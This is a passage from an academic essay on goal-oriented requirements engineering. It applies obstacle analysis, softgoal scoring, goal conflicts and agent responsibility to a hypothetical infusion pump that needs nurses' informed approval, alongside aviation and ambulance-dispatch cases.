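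The crew also made mistakes. According to the report, they disregarded signs of a strong tailwind, failed to consider whether the runway was long enough for their speed, and tried to brake when they should have abandoned the landing. They also seem to have believed that both landing gears were down. The report calls the aircraft serviceable, although three of the four tyres on its main landing gear were considerably worn, which could have helped it to aquaplane. The lock was therefore not the only cause, but it took away a means of control that the crew was trying to use. The braking software applied a rule chosen by its designers, and nobody on board could override it.

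The textbook example simplifies the accident, in which compression of the shock absorbers, not the turning of the wheels, controlled the reversers. Aquaplaning did occur, but its recorded effect was weaker braking later on. The obstacles wheels not out, wheels blocked and aquaplaning form a domain-complete set for the textbook model, but that set leaves out a landing on one leg. To find that obstacle, an analyst would have had to negate a different assumption, that a plane moving on the runway has both shock absorbers compressed.

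### Unread approvals

At Warsaw, people gave an order and the machine did not carry it out. The infusion pump can fail the other way round, when the machine waits for an order and the order has no thought behind it. Negating assumption A gives the obstacle:

◊(for some *n* and *c*: Approved(*n*, *c*) ∧ ¬Endorsed(*n*, *c*))

At some moment, a nurse has approved a change that she has not understood or has not endorsed. To find out how this could happen, the analyst asks what endorsement requires.

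| Endorsing a change requires | Obstacle if this is missing |
|---|---|
| Having read the reason for it | *Unread screen*: the nurse presses the button without looking |
| A reason that does not mislead | *Misleading explanation*: the pump reports rising pain, but a sensor has slipped |
| Agreeing with it | *Pressure to approve*: the nurse thinks the dose is wrong, but her manager wants no delays |

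Pressure belongs here only if the nurse acts against her own judgement. If she agrees with the change but could not have refused it, A is true, but F, the assumption that nurses are free to refuse, is false.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier also offer informal checklists, which are quicker than the derivation but less reliable. An agent who needs information may get it too late, have an outdated version, infer the wrong thing from it, or confuse one thing with another. A nurse might read the explanation for the patient in bed 4 and approve the change for bed 5. The checklists also include a known problem in aviation, where pilots become confused about what the cockpit software is doing.

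The three obstacles in the table form a complete set only if a property like the one about free-running wheels holds: a nurse who has read a sound explanation and agrees with the change has understood it. This doesn't hold for a nurse who never learned how the pump arrives at its proposals. The analyst can add lack of training as a fourth obstacle, but a trained nurse may still misread a number at four in the morning. Engineers can test whether unblocked wheels turn on a dry runway, but to complete the list of obstacles to understanding, somebody has to decide what counts as understanding a dose change, which depends partly on what the hospital wants from its nurses.

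Suppose the pump makes 2,000 large changes a year, one nurse approves each of them, and nurses approve 5% without reading the screen. Then 100 large changes a year have no informed approver. The pump still meets all its requirements, because it shows the reason, waits for approval and logs the approval every time. The log doesn't show which changes were approved without reading the screen.

An obstacle to a subgoal threatens the parent goal but does not necessarily defeat it. The calculation above assumes a single approver. If a second nurse had understood and endorsed one of those changes, A would still be false of the first nurse, but the parent goal G would hold, because it requires only that *some* nurse has endorsed the change.

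### Ways to resolve an obstacle

An analyst who has found an obstacle can try to eliminate it, make it rarer, or limit the damage. Van Lamsweerde and Letier describe a range of strategies for doing this. When the obstacle is unread approvals, the choice of strategy makes a large difference to how a ward runs.

*Prevention* adds a goal that the obstacle never occurs, here that no nurse approves a change without reading the reason. The pump cannot detect whether the nurse has read the reason, so the new goal needs its own refinement. In *Integrating Exception Handling in Goal Models*, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde require that an obstacle not obstruct its own countermeasure. Making the nurse tick a box to confirm that she has read the screen fails this test, because a nurse who approves without reading will also tick the box. Asking her to type in the new dose is better, since she must at least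 look at the number, but she can copy it without considering the reason for the change.

*Goal substitution* replaces the part of the tree where the problem occurs. Nurses could work out and enter large changes themselves, with the pump making only small ones, so there would be no proposals for them to approve without checking. The hospital would lose some of the benefit of an automatic pump and would have to analyse new obstacles, such as typing errors and late doses.

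With *agent substitution*, the hospital gives the task to someone more likely to do it well, perhaps a pharmacist who has time to read each explanation. Van Lamsweerde and Letier suggest letting a secretary respond for a busy participant in a meeting scheduler, where it matters little who does the job. For the pump, the choice of agent also determines who is accountable for the treatment. A pharmacist who never sees the patient may understand the drug better than the nurse but know less about the patient.

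*Weakening the goal* means rewriting it so that it no longer covers the troublesome cases. The analyst could replace A with a more modest assumption:

- **A′:** Approved(*n*, *c*) ∧ Read(*n*, *c*) ⇒ Endorsed(*n*, *c*)

An unread approval does not violate A′. But A′ and R no longer entail G, so either R or G has to change too. One option is to strengthen R so that the pump acts only on approvals by nurses who have read the reason, but the pump cannot detect whether they have. The other is to weaken G so that it covers only changes whose reason the approving nurse has read. This makes the model correct again, but only because G no longer covers the 100 changes that were the problem.

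Weakening a goal can be legitimate, because the original may have been too ideal. Van Lamsweerde and Letier weaken one goal so that an ambulance breaking down on the way no longer violates it. They then strengthen a related goal so that it requires the service to mobilise an ambulance that doesn't break down before it arrives. Weakening a goal is dangerous when nobody is asked to do more to compensate.

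*Mitigation* lets the obstacle occur sometimes but limits its consequences. A strong form achieves a higher goal even when the lower one fails. If water flows into a mine faster than the pumps can remove it, an alarm and an evacuation can still stop miners from drowning. The hospital could have the pump raise doses gradually and have a second nurse review each large change within fifteen minutes. This might well protect the patient from an overdose, but it does not achieve G, which requires endorsement *before* the change. Before the hospital can call the review a success, it has to decide whether a prompt review satisfies the value of human responsibility.

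A hospital could also take a gentler approach, either reducing unread approvals by having the pump make fewer proposals per shift or deciding that the obstacle is too minor to act on. Van Lamsweerde and Letier leave the choice among strategies to an analysis of risks, costs and benefits, which they do not provide.

### The London Ambulance Service

Van Lamsweerde and Letier tried their method on the London Ambulance Service's computer-aided dispatch system, which broke down twice, in October and November 1992. They reconstructed the system's goals from the official inquiry report, derived obstacles to the lowest-level goals, and compared these obstacles with what had happened. The obstacles covered the problems that occurred in the two failures, and many others that could have occurred but did not.

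Several of them concerned people who did not behave as the designers had assumed:

- crews took a different vehicle from the one the system had allocated;
- crews did not press the buttons that told the system what they were doing, or pressed them in the wrong order;
- messages failed to arrive because of radio blackspots and congestion.

The first two are much like an unread approval, because in each case the software depended on a human action it could not enforce.

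Van Lamsweerde and Letier list several solutions to the problem of crews taking the wrong vehicle. The station's printed order could omit the location of the incident, so that crews would have to get it from the terminal in the right ambulance. Crews could report a swap by radio. Managers could reward crews for following the allocation or discourage them from departing from it. The system could also send the order to the station and let the crews choose the vehicle. The first and last solutions would both remove the obstacle, but the first takes the choice of vehicle away from the crews and the last gives it to them. A manager's choice between these two should depend on why crews were swapping vehicles, because if they had good reasons, the obstacle was partly a fault in the goal.

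The match with the 1992 failures is encouraging but limited evidence for the method. The analysts knew how the system had failed and built their goal model from the report that described the failure, so they may have included goals and domain properties that a team working in 1991 would have missed. In a fairer test, analysts who did not know the outcome would apply the method.

### Generating and repairing automatically

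Deriving obstacles by hand is slow, and it is easy to miss some. In 2012, Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues, in *Generating Obstacle Conditions for Requirements Completeness*, automated most of the work with a loop:

1. The tool builds a model of every behaviour that the known domain properties allow.
2. A model checker finds one behaviour that violates the goal and one that satisfies it.
3. A learning program proposes conditions that are present in the violation and absent from the success. These are candidate obstacles.
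4. An engineer selects the likely and serious ones, and can add domain properties.
5. The tool assumes that the selected obstacles do not occur, and starts again.

The loop stops when the model checker finds no more violations, and the set of obstacles is then domain-complete. In a small example, where a train must stop at a stop signal, the tool finds two obstacles: the driver ignores the signal, or the driver can't see it. On the London Ambulance case, the tool produced all the obstacles that van Lamsweerde and Letier had derived by hand, plus others, including one in which ambulances lose their allocation to an incident.

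This is an advance in thoroughness, but the train example shows that the tool depends on what its users already know. The engineers had entered the fact that a train stops only if its driver is responsive and the signal is visible. The two obstacles are the negations of those two conditions, combined with the signal being set to stop. If nobody had mentioned the driver's responsiveness, the loop could not have generated inattention as an obstacle. A hospital using the tool would likewise have to supply the fact that endorsement requires reading, and the tool would not reveal pressure from managers if the hospital had never thought about it.

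*Risk-Driven Revision of Requirements Models* (Alrajeh, van Lamsweerde and colleagues, 2016) went on to automate some of the repairs. In its example, a car releases its handbrake when the engine revs up, on the assumption that the driver has pressed the accelerator, but air conditioning can also make the engine rev. The tool can replace the faulty goals with ones that use a handbrake button, and it carries the change through the rest of the model. A revision counts as *safe* if it meets four conditions: the revised goal is consistent with the domain, the obstacle no longer obstructs it, the changes do not let the same obstacle obstruct other revised goals, and every refinement in the model is still complete and consistent.

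"Safe" in this sense is a weak assurance for human oversight. Suppose the hospital drops the word "informed", so that G requires only that some nurse has approved each large change. The new goal is consistent, an unread approval does not obstruct it, no other goal needs revising, and requirement R entails it without any assumption about nurses. It therefore meets all four conditions, but it abandons the reason for asking a nurse. Deleting one word also fits the recommendation in *Risk-Driven Revision* to change the model as little as possible.

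### Probabilities

Nobody expects every ambulance to arrive on time, so a goal that a single late arrival violates isn't much use for planning. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde (2013), in *Assessing requirements-related risks through probabilistic goals and obstacles*, let goals specify how often they must hold. For a goal that says what must happen when a condition C holds, they define the probability of satisfaction as the share of behaviours with C in which the required thing happens. They then compare two numbers:

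severity of violation = required degree of satisfaction − estimated probability of satisfaction

A positive result means that the system falls short.

In Cailliau and van Lamsweerde's ambulance example, a standard requires an ambulance to reach the scene within 14 minutes in 95% of cases. They use illustrative figures for what could delay an ambulance on its way. Crews go to unfamiliar areas 20% of the time, the satellite navigation fails 10% of the time, and when both happen the ambulance gets lost in 95% of cases. This gives a 1.9% chance of getting lost (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.95). Another 2% of ambulances get stuck in traffic and 0.5% break down. Nearly all of these ambulances arrive late, so about 4.3% of all ambulances miss the 11 minutes allowed for the drive. After adding the delays in allocating and mobilising ambulances, they estimate that the service meets the 14-minute target in 92.8%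 of cases. The severity is the shortfall from the required 95%, which is 2.2 percentage points.

The calculation also helps planners set priorities. In this model, none of the three road problems alone brings the service below 95%, but any two together do. Getting lost and getting stuck in traffic are the most damaging pair, so the planners should deal with those first.

For the invented pump, a nurse read the reason in 1,900 of 2,000 cases, so the estimated probability of satisfying G is 95% if we ignore the other obstacles. A hospital that required 99% would face a severity of 4 points and might decide to have a second nurse approve every large change. If the second nurse also skipped the screen 5% of the time, independently of the first, both would miss the reason in only 0.25% of cases, or 5 changes a year. But nurses on a busy ward skip screens for the same reasons. If the second nurse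 skipped 60% of the screens that the first one skipped, 60 changes a year would still have no informed approver. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde's method can handle such dependence by treating "only the first", "only the second" and "both" as separate obstacles, but someone has to notice the dependence and estimate it.

Estimating is harder for the pump than for the ambulances. An ambulance service can count navigation failures and breakdowns, but the 5% for the pump would have to come from indirect evidence, such as nurses' answers to questions.

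An average can also hide who bears the risk. Suppose 500 of the 2,000 changes happen at night, and 80 of the 100 unread approvals are among them. Then 16% of night-time changes have no informed approver, compared with 1.3% in the daytime, yet the hospital would exactly meet a 95% target for the whole year. A patient treated at night could still reasonably object, because the hospital promised human responsibility for *her* treatment, and good oversight of other people's treatment doesn't make up for its absence in hers.

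### When careful oversight is the obstacle

An obstacle obstructs a goal if it entails that the goal is false, so the goal must be either true or false of a given behaviour. Alrajeh and colleagues' tool and Cailliau and van Lamsweerde's probabilities cover only such goals, not softgoals. There is no agreed test for whether a behaviour satisfies a value like human responsibility. The thirty small increases that doubled a dose overnight look very much like an obstacle to responsibility, but an analyst can't derive them from the word "responsibility".

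Obstacle analysis becomes useful again once someone writes down part of what responsibility requires, such as that *people are responsible for a treatment only if somebody decided on the total dose*. Asking how that condition could fail quickly leads to a series of small changes that nobody added up. So the method can help critics search systematically for counterexamples to a bridging premise, as long as they supply the moral statement to start from. It will find obstacles to a mistaken statement just as efficiently.

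The same is true of goals. Suppose a manager who dislikes delays adds the goal that *a nurse answers every proposal within thirty seconds*, and that reading the explanation properly takes at least forty. A nurse who reads it properly before answering violates the goal. This can happen, so her reading is an obstacle by the definition.

The strategies apply to this obstacle unchanged. The hospital could prevent it by hiding the explanation, reduce it by penalising slow nurses, or substitute an agent by letting software approve the pump's proposals. Each would help to meet the thirty-second goal but would make informed approval rarer or end it. An analyst would see this harm in the model only if the model also contained the goal of informed approval. The two goals would then conflict, and the definition of an obstacle would not determine which should take priority.

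## Softgoals, contribution links and value conflict

A KAOS analyst can give informed approval a higher priority level than an answer within thirty seconds. But a behaviour either meets each of these goals or violates it, so an analyst can't use them to represent doing slightly better on one and slightly worse on the other. Softgoal notations start from aims that a system can meet more or less well, so analysts can use them to represent a trade-off between accountability and speed. However, once analysts put numbers on the contribution links, a design that breaks a moral norm can get the same score as one that respects it.

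### Softgoals and qualities

The family began with the NFR (non-functional requirements) framework, which John Mylopoulos, Lawrence Chung and Brian Nixon described in 1992. Non-functional requirements include security and ease of use. Because there is no exact point at which a program becomes easy to use, they called such aims *softgoals* and asked only whether a system *satisfices* them, the economist Herbert Simon's word for choosing an option that is good enough. *Analyzing Goal Models* reports that i* took softgoals and the links between them from the NFR framework, and that a reduced version of i* became the Goal-oriented Requirement Language (GRL). The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU (2018), defines GRL as one half of its User Requirements Notation and intends it mainly for non-functional requirements and quality attributes.

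Softgoals serve a different purpose from the goals in the last two sections. Van Lamsweerde explains in *Reasoning About Alternative Requirements Options* that engineers derive a system's operations from goals with a clear-cut test, and use softgoals to choose between options. For example, people can't say whether a meeting scheduler satisfies the goal of reducing the organiser's workload, but they can say that one scheduler reduces it more than another. Van Lamsweerde also warns against treating every non-functional goal as soft. Keeping sensitive information secret is traditionally classed as a non-functional goal, yet a single leak violates it. The pump's tree contains both kinds of goal, since accountability is a matter of degree, but the requirement that a nurse approve a large dose change is either met or not.

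*iStar 2.0 Language Guide* (Dalpiaz, Franch and Horkoff, 2016) replaced softgoals with *qualities* because modellers had drawn the line between goals and softgoals in different places. A quality is an attribute that an actor wants to some level, which the analyst may define precisely or leave vague. In iStar 2.0, one quality cannot refine another. An analyst who models transparency and accountability as qualities can therefore connect them only with a contribution link, and never has to ask whether one entails the other.

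Some requirements researchers now model human values as softgoals too, but there is reason for caution. In *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems*, a workshop paper from June 2026, Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues treat quality attributes such as safety and security as means of supporting values such as health and privacy, and point out that a system can have the attribute and still fail to support the value. A simplified interface may improve usability for most people but remove information that some users depend on. On the ward, a softgoal labelled "accountability" could easily come to mean complete logs, which are much easier to improve than accountability itself.

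### Contribution links and labels

In iStar 2.0, a contribution link represents evidence about a quality. There are four types, illustrated here with accountability for the pump's dose changes.

| Link | Evidence about the quality | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Make | Sufficient evidence that it is satisfied | A named nurse decides every dose |
| Help | Weak evidence that it is satisfied | The pump logs each approval |
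| Hurt | Weak evidence against it | Nurses share one login |
| Break | Sufficient evidence against it | The pump deletes its log every night |

These links suit the loose upper part of a values hierarchy better than entailment does, but they don't mean the same thing as "for the sake of". For example, a loud alarm might help accountability by waking the supervisor, even though the hospital installed it only to wake the nurse. A *help* link also covers several of the relations that van de Poel's phrase can stand for, so it doesn't distinguish enabling a norm from contributing to it. An analyst who draws a *make* link from the approval norm to responsibility is asserting the bridging premise again.

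The NFR framework has a procedure for working out the links' combined effect. Van Lamsweerde describes four labels for a softgoal: satisficed (S), denied (D), conflicting (C) and undetermined (U). Labels propagate upwards from the design options. A satisficed node gives its parent a D through a negative link. It gives only inconclusive support (U+) through a positive link, unless all of the parent's subgoals are satisficed, in which case the parent is too. A denied node gives its parent a D through a positive link. The analyst then replaces each U+ with an ordinary label, and each node keeps its lowest label, where C ranks below U, and U ranks below both S and D.

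Suppose approval before a dose change helps accountability and hurts speed of treatment, and both softgoals contribute positively to *good treatment*.

1. Accountability gets an S and speed gets a D.
2. Good treatment receives U+ from accountability and D from speed.
3. The analyst turns U+ into U, since accountability alone doesn't make treatment good. U and D merge into U.

If the pump acts at once and a nurse reviews the change afterwards, speed gets the S, accountability gets the D, and good treatment is again undetermined. Van Lamsweerde's meeting scheduler example has the same result. Emailing people to ask when they are free and reading their electronic calendars both get a U at the top, although the labels that produced the calendar option's U include a D. He concludes that labels soon become inconclusive as they propagate upward, that they have no clear meaning in terms of what the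 system does, and that the procedure treats all the lowest-level softgoals as equally important.

### Scores and weights

Van Lamsweerde's remedy is to measure. Each softgoal gets a *fit criterion*, for instance that the scheduler contacts each participant at most four times. The analyst estimates the relevant quantity for each option and converts it into a score:

score = 1 − |ideal value − estimated value| / maximum acceptable value

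Email needs two contacts per participant, which scores 0.5 on a scale where zero is ideal and four is the maximum. The analyst multiplies each score by the softgoal's weight and adds the results. In van Lamsweerde's first estimate, email totals 0.73 and calendars 0.55 when knowing people's true availability carries half the weight, so the totals distinguish two options that the labels could not.

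GRL offers both approaches. Amyot (2015), in workshop slides about teaching the language, describes a qualitative scale for early modelling and a numerical one, such as 0 to 100, for when people know more. In a typical numerical evaluation, a tool multiplies the satisfaction of each source by the weight of its link and adds up the products. But no calculation is official, so two teams could agree on every link in a model and still report different results. The ITU standard presents a quantitative and a qualitative algorithm as examples in an appendix, and Amyot lists seven.

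### Two pump designs with one total

In this example, the hospital gives accountability a weight of 60% and speed of treatment 40%. Design A requires a nurse's approval before any large change. Design B makes the change at once and has a nurse review it afterwards.

The analyst measures accountability by the share of large changes that a nurse can explain a week later, and speed by the minutes between the pump's proposal and the change. The ideal wait is zero minutes and the maximum is ten. Under Design A, nurses can explain 90% of changes and the average wait is seven minutes. Under Design B, they can explain 50% and the average wait is one minute.

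| | Weight | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 0.6 | 90 | 50 |
| Speed | 0.4 | 30 | 90 |
| **Total** | | 54 + 12 = **66** | 30 + 36 = **66** |

The norm forbids large changes without a nurse's informed approval, and under Design B every large change happens without such approval. In the table, Design B loses forty points on one line for this violation and regains them on the next for its speed.

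The problem comes from adding the scores, so more careful measurement wouldn't remove it. Letier and van Lamsweerde (2004), in *Reasoning about Partial Goal Satisfaction for Requirements and Design Engineering*, point out that weights in such an average are rates of substitution between criteria. Here, cutting the average wait by one minute adds ten points for speed, or four to the total. A loss of 6.7 points for accountability cancels this out. On a ward with 2,000 large changes a year, a one-minute cut therefore offsets about 133 changes that no nurse can explain. A hospital board that approved "60% accountability, 40% speed" might hesitate over the same weights stated this way.

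A small change in the weights can also reverse the ranking. Design A wins by one point with weights of 61% and 39%, and Design B wins by one point with 59% and 41%. It's hard to imagine what evidence would show that 61% is right and 59% is wrong.

### Partial satisfaction

Letier and van Lamsweerde raise a similar complaint about subjective scores in general. They ask what it means for the softgoal "fast intervention" to be satisfied to degree 0.7, and how anyone could check, even after the system is running, that a contribution's weight of 3 or 5 was correct. Their alternative keeps a goal's ordinary definition and adds *quality variables* and *objective functions*. A quality variable is a random quantity in the world, such as an ambulance's response time. An objective function is something to maximise or minimise, such as the probability that the response time is at most 14 minutes.

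Equations then connect the variables of a goal to those of its subgoals. Response time, for example, is the sum of the time needed to mobilise an ambulance, the expected driving time and any delay on the road. Letier and van Lamsweerde used plausible but fictitious estimates to compare three designs for London's ambulance service against government targets of 50% of responses within 8 minutes and 95% within 14.

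| Design | Within 8 minutes | Within 14 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Paper-based | 30% | 84% |
| Automated call-taking and allocation | 47% | 93% |
| Automated mobilisation as well | 52% | 95% |

Only the most automated design meets both targets, and its lead depends on the computer having good information. If failed mobilisations and wrong records of which ambulances are free both become much more common, its figures fall to 45% and 90%. Managers can later compare these estimates with what happens on the road, which they could not do with a score such as 0.7.

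The method would work well for the pump's speed, but accountability is harder to measure. Letier and van Lamsweerde warn that choosing the wrong objective function may lead to wrong decisions, and the share of changes a nurse can explain may well be a wrong one. Under Design B, a nurse who explains a change is explaining something nobody decided. The hospital could instead measure the share of large changes that a nurse understood and endorsed beforehand, and Design B would score zero. To choose between the two measures, the hospital would have to decide what accountability is.

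The method also does not balance one objective against another. Letier and van Lamsweerde suggest adding techniques from multicriteria decision-making for goals that conflict. If those techniques use weighted averages, someone must again decide how many minutes count as much as one unexplained change.

### The norm as a constraint

The obvious fix is to write the norm as a hard goal, discard every design that violates it, and score only the rest. This excludes Design B before scoring. Analysts can do this in iStar 2.0, which has both goals and qualities. The approach also matches a common view of norms as limits on how people may pursue their other aims.

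The constraint does correct the comparison between A and B, but it gives the norm unlimited weight. Suppose Design C waits for approval except in emergencies when no nurse can answer, which happens 20 times a year. It scores 89 for accountability and 45 for speed, a total of 71.4. The constraint excludes it just as it excludes Design B, which violates the norm 2,000 times. The constraint would also keep Design A no matter how much harm patients suffered while waiting.

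The analyst might add a maximum waiting time as a second hard goal, and then find that no design satisfies both goals in every situation. Deciding to make one aim hard and leave another soft is a judgement about which matters more. An iStar 2.0 diagram shows this judgement only by drawing the hard goal as an oval and the soft one as a cloud.

### Divergent goals

KAOS has a more precise account of what happens when two hard goals collide. Van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier (1998), in *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering*, studied *divergence*, a weaker form of conflict than contradiction. Divergent goals can all hold at once until particular circumstances arise, and a *boundary condition* describes those circumstances. In the version given by Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues (2016), in *Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking*, a boundary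 condition BC for goals G₁, …, Gₙ must meet three requirements:

1. *Inconsistency*: BC, the domain properties and all the goals together entail a contradiction.
2. *Minimality*: if any one goal is removed, the contradiction disappears.
3. *Non-triviality*: BC is more than a restatement that the goals do not all hold.

In one example, a mine's drainage pump should be on when the water is high and off when there is methane. Both goals can hold for years, but they become inconsistent if the water is high while methane is present. Degiovanni and colleagues' program finds such conditions automatically. It builds a graph of all the histories that satisfy the goals, then looks for situations that the graph leaves out. Some rule languages have their own conflict checkers.

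For the infusion pump, take requirement R from the earlier proof and a new goal T about urgent changes. Let Urgent(*c*) mean that the pump is proposing *c* as urgent at this moment, and let the subscript ≤2 limit an operator to the next two minutes. For every *c*:

- **R:** Exec(*c*) ∧ Large(*c*) ⇒ for some *n*, Approved(*n*, *c*)
- **T:** Urgent(*c*) ⇒ ◊≤2 Exec(*c*)

The candidate boundary condition is that, for some *c*:

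- **BC:** ◊(Urgent(*c*) ∧ Large(*c*) ∧ □≤2 (for no *n*, Approved(*n*, *c*)))

In words, the pump at some point proposes a change that is both urgent and large, and no nurse has approved it by the end of the next two minutes. The contradiction follows quickly:

1. Take a moment at which the situation in BC arises. By T, the pump carries out *c* within two minutes.
2. A change's size is fixed, so *c* is still large when the pump carries it out. By R, some nurse has approved it by then.
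3. But BC says that no nurse has approved *c* at any point in those two minutes.

BC is minimal because the pump could go ahead if R were dropped and could wait if T were dropped. It is also non-trivial because a broken pump that ignores an approved urgent change violates T even when a nurse answered immediately.

The boundary condition is more informative for a hospital than the two totals of 66. The matrix treats accountability and speed as conflicting in all 2,000 large changes, while the boundary condition identifies the 20 in which the hospital can't have both approval and a timely dose. In the rest, the hospital can meet both goals.

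Van Lamsweerde and colleagues resolve divergences by introducing new goals or rewriting existing specifications. The ward could add the goal that a nurse who can approve changes is always within two minutes' reach. This would prevent the situation, but it costs money and fails when two emergencies coincide. If the hospital can't afford it, it could rewrite R to let the pump act alone when nobody answers, which gives Design C. Or it could rewrite T so that the two minutes start only when a nurse is free, which leaves the patient waiting. It could also have the pump split an urgent change into steps too small to need approval. That would make the model consistent too, but only by allowing the series of small increases that had already exposed a weakness in the norm.

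All four revisions remove the contradiction. The logic gives no reason to prefer one to another, so the hospital still has to decide how much risk to a patient justifies acting without a nurse.

### Values without a common scale

A weighted sum requires a rate at which speed makes up for lost accountability. Some philosophers deny that every pair of values has such a rate. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz called two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. One sign of this is that a small improvement to one option doesn't settle the choice.

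Suppose engineers speed up Design B by six seconds, which raises its speed score from 90 to 91 and its total from 66 to 66.4. If the designs had been equally good, Design B would now be better. But a head nurse who was torn between them is unlikely to be persuaded by six seconds, and she isn't obviously being irrational. If she is right, the equal totals were misleading. Adjusting the weights can't fix this, because two totals are either equal or one is larger, while Raz's relation holds when neither design is better and they aren't equally good.

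A defender of the formula can answer that hospitals trade speed against accountability whenever they set staffing levels, so their decisions already imply a rate. But those decisions may well imply several different rates, and even a consistent rate would only show what the hospital has been willing to do.

An analyst who thinks the values are incommensurable can leave out the total. Design A is better on accountability and Design B on speed, so neither dominates. A design with scores of 45 and 85 would still be ruled out, because Design B scores higher on both. Comparing designs this way rules out fewer options than a sum does, but it needs no exchange rate. The label U means that the evidence is inconclusive, so it is the wrong label for incommensurability, which can remain even when the head nurse knows everything relevant about both designs.

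Recent proposals for handling values in software engineering leave this matter open. Wohlrab, Herrmann and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting value-aware software engineering through traceability and value tactics*, link values to requirements through reusable design decisions, such as keeping user information private by default. When values conflict, they assign the values to different *personas* (fictional users) and let stakeholders negotiate which personas take priority. They list how to help people weigh values such as national security and privacy as an open research question. Herrmann and colleagues ask that representations of values be comparable, so that people can see tensions, negotiate them and document the compromise. This comparison may require only setting the options side by side, which is compatible with Raz's view.

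### What a justified choice leaves behind

Suppose the hospital chooses Design A for good reasons. At three in the morning, all the nurses are trying to resuscitate one patient while another lies in severe pain, and the pump waits eleven minutes for an approval. Nobody has broken a rule, and the hospital might choose the same design again. Yet the hospital still seems to owe the second patient something, at least an explanation.

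Bernard Williams gave the classic defence of this thought in his 1965 paper "Ethical Consistency". He argued that when two moral demands conflict and a person rightly acts on one, the other does not disappear, and regret can be appropriate even though the decision was correct. Philosophers now call what remains *moral residue*, which may include a duty to apologise or make amends. Many consequentialists would disagree, saying that a hospital that chose the best available option has wronged nobody, and that apologising is a good policy because it comforts patients.

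The weighted total does not record residue. Design A's score of 30 for speed already includes the patient's wait, and the wait has no further consequence once the scores are added up. KAOS resolutions have a similar effect. If the hospital rewrites T so that the two minutes start only when a nurse is free, the pump violates no goal during those eleven minutes, and an auditor who reads only the final model would find nothing wrong.

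Analysts can partly express residue in a goal model, which they cannot do with incommensurability. They could add an Achieve goal that *whenever a patient waits more than ten minutes for an urgent change, a senior nurse explains why within a day*, and a program can check the hospital's records against it. However, people have to recognise the residue before they can write the goal, and a tool that reports the revised model as conflict-free gives them no reason to look for it.

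### Links as a record of judgement

Users of softgoal notations can reasonably reply to much of this criticism that a contribution link records a judgement people have made and need not compute one for them. According to the University of Toronto's description of GRL, its models help people answer why designers chose a certain behaviour, what alternatives they considered and which criteria they used. Amyot likewise sees value in making trade-offs explicit. Even the NFR procedure stops for the analyst to decide what each U+ should become.

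Understood this way, the table for Designs A and B is useful as long as nobody adds up the columns. The board can see from it that Design B is much faster and that nurses could explain only half of its large changes. If the board then chooses Design A, the model still records the speed that the board gave up. The reply is weaker for numerical weights, because there is little reason to record that accountability counts for 60% unless somebody intends to multiply by it.

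A link also doesn't show the evidence behind it. "Review afterwards *helps* accountability" looks the same in the diagram whether the analyst spent a month interviewing nurses or guessed. In *Rationalization of Goal Models in GRL using Formal Argumentation*, van Zee, Bex and Ghanavati (2015) address this by attaching arguments and evidence to the elements of a GRL model. Other arguments can attack these, and a program computes which elements remain acceptable. (The PRAISE pattern for ethics assurance cases also calls for an argument behind each trade-off.) A nurse could attack the link about reviews with evidence that reviewers approve nearly everything, and the link would no longer be acceptable unless somebody countered her argument. If nobody with that experience takes part in the modelling, the link goes unchallenged and the program reports it as acceptable.

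## Agents, assignments and dependencies

If the infusion pump gives a patient too much of a drug, the family will want to know who is accountable. A KAOS model can show who was able to carry out each goal, and an i* model can show who was relying on whom. Analysts need other notations, based on promises or legal rights, to record what the hospital owed the patient, and they can't determine from any of these models whether anyone deserves blame.

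### Who can take on a goal

An *agent* in KAOS is anything that acts, whether a person, a program or a device. Letier and van Lamsweerde give each agent one list of variables that it monitors and another of variables that it controls. Several agents may monitor the same variable, but only one may control it. An agent *ag* that is responsible for a goal G must behave so that each of its possible runs is a history that G allows:

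RUN(*ag*) ⊆ HIST(G)

Before assigning G, the analyst has to check that the agent can *realize* it. This means that some behavior, based only on what the agent monitors and controls, gives RUN(*ag*) = HIST(G). Requiring equality rules out the pump that never makes large changes.

Suppose the hospital wants to make the nurse responsible for stopping an overdose within two minutes. Let Flow be the rate at which the drug actually enters the patient's bloodstream. The goal is:

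- Flow > Limit ⇒ ◊≤2 Stopped

The nurse can't see Flow. She sees a number on the screen, Shown, which comes from a sensor inside the pump. She doesn't control the pump's motor either, only its stop button. So the analyst can't assign her this goal, even if the hospital has written into its policy that nurses are responsible for the dose. The goal needs splitting among three agents:

- **Sensor:** at every moment, Shown = Flow
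- **Nurse:** Shown > Limit ⇒ ◊≤1 Pressed
- **Pump:** Pressed ⇒ ◊≤1 Stopped

These entail the original goal, and each agent can do its part. The nurse is now responsible for her response to the screen. If the sensor slips and the screen shows a normal rate during an overdose, she meets her goal by doing nothing. Letier and van Lamsweerde call the sensor's part an *accuracy goal*, and complain that writers on formal specification often neglect such goals even though many serious accidents involve them.

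Letier and van Lamsweerde also prove that an agent cannot realize a goal exactly when at least one of five conditions holds.

| Condition | An assignment to the nurse that it rules out |
|---|---|
| Lack of monitorability | Stop the pump when the true flow is too high, if she sees only the screen |
| Lack of controllability | Keep the sensor accurate, if only technicians may open the pump |
| Reference to the future | Refuse every change to which the patient will later react badly |
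| External unachievability | Replace a faulty pump within ten minutes, if the ward may have no spare |
| Unbounded achievement | Review every change eventually, with no deadline |

One goal can fail in several ways. London's dispatch software could not be responsible for getting a nearby ambulance on its way because it could not observe the ambulances' actual locations, could not make a crew set out, and could not succeed when no ambulance was near.

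### Ought implies can

Many philosophers accept that *ought implies can*, meaning that nobody has an obligation to do what they are unable to do. The realizability rule is a related formal principle. On a ward, it would help keep people from concluding, after a patient has reacted badly to a drug, that the nurse should have refused the change. The table's third row excludes that assignment because she would have had to act on something that had not happened yet. The hospital can ask her to refuse changes that conflict with the allergies in the patient's record, which she can read. In the last row, the nurse is able to review every change, and the goal is unrealizable only because it has no deadline.

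The resemblance is only partial, because philosophers mostly use the principle to excuse people, whereas an analyst who finds an unrealizable goal changes the design, perhaps by adding a second sensor. Inability also doesn't always excuse someone. If the nurse had turned the screen to the wall because its light bothered her, she would have been unable to see the overdose, but people could trace her responsibility back to that choice, as they do with drunk drivers.

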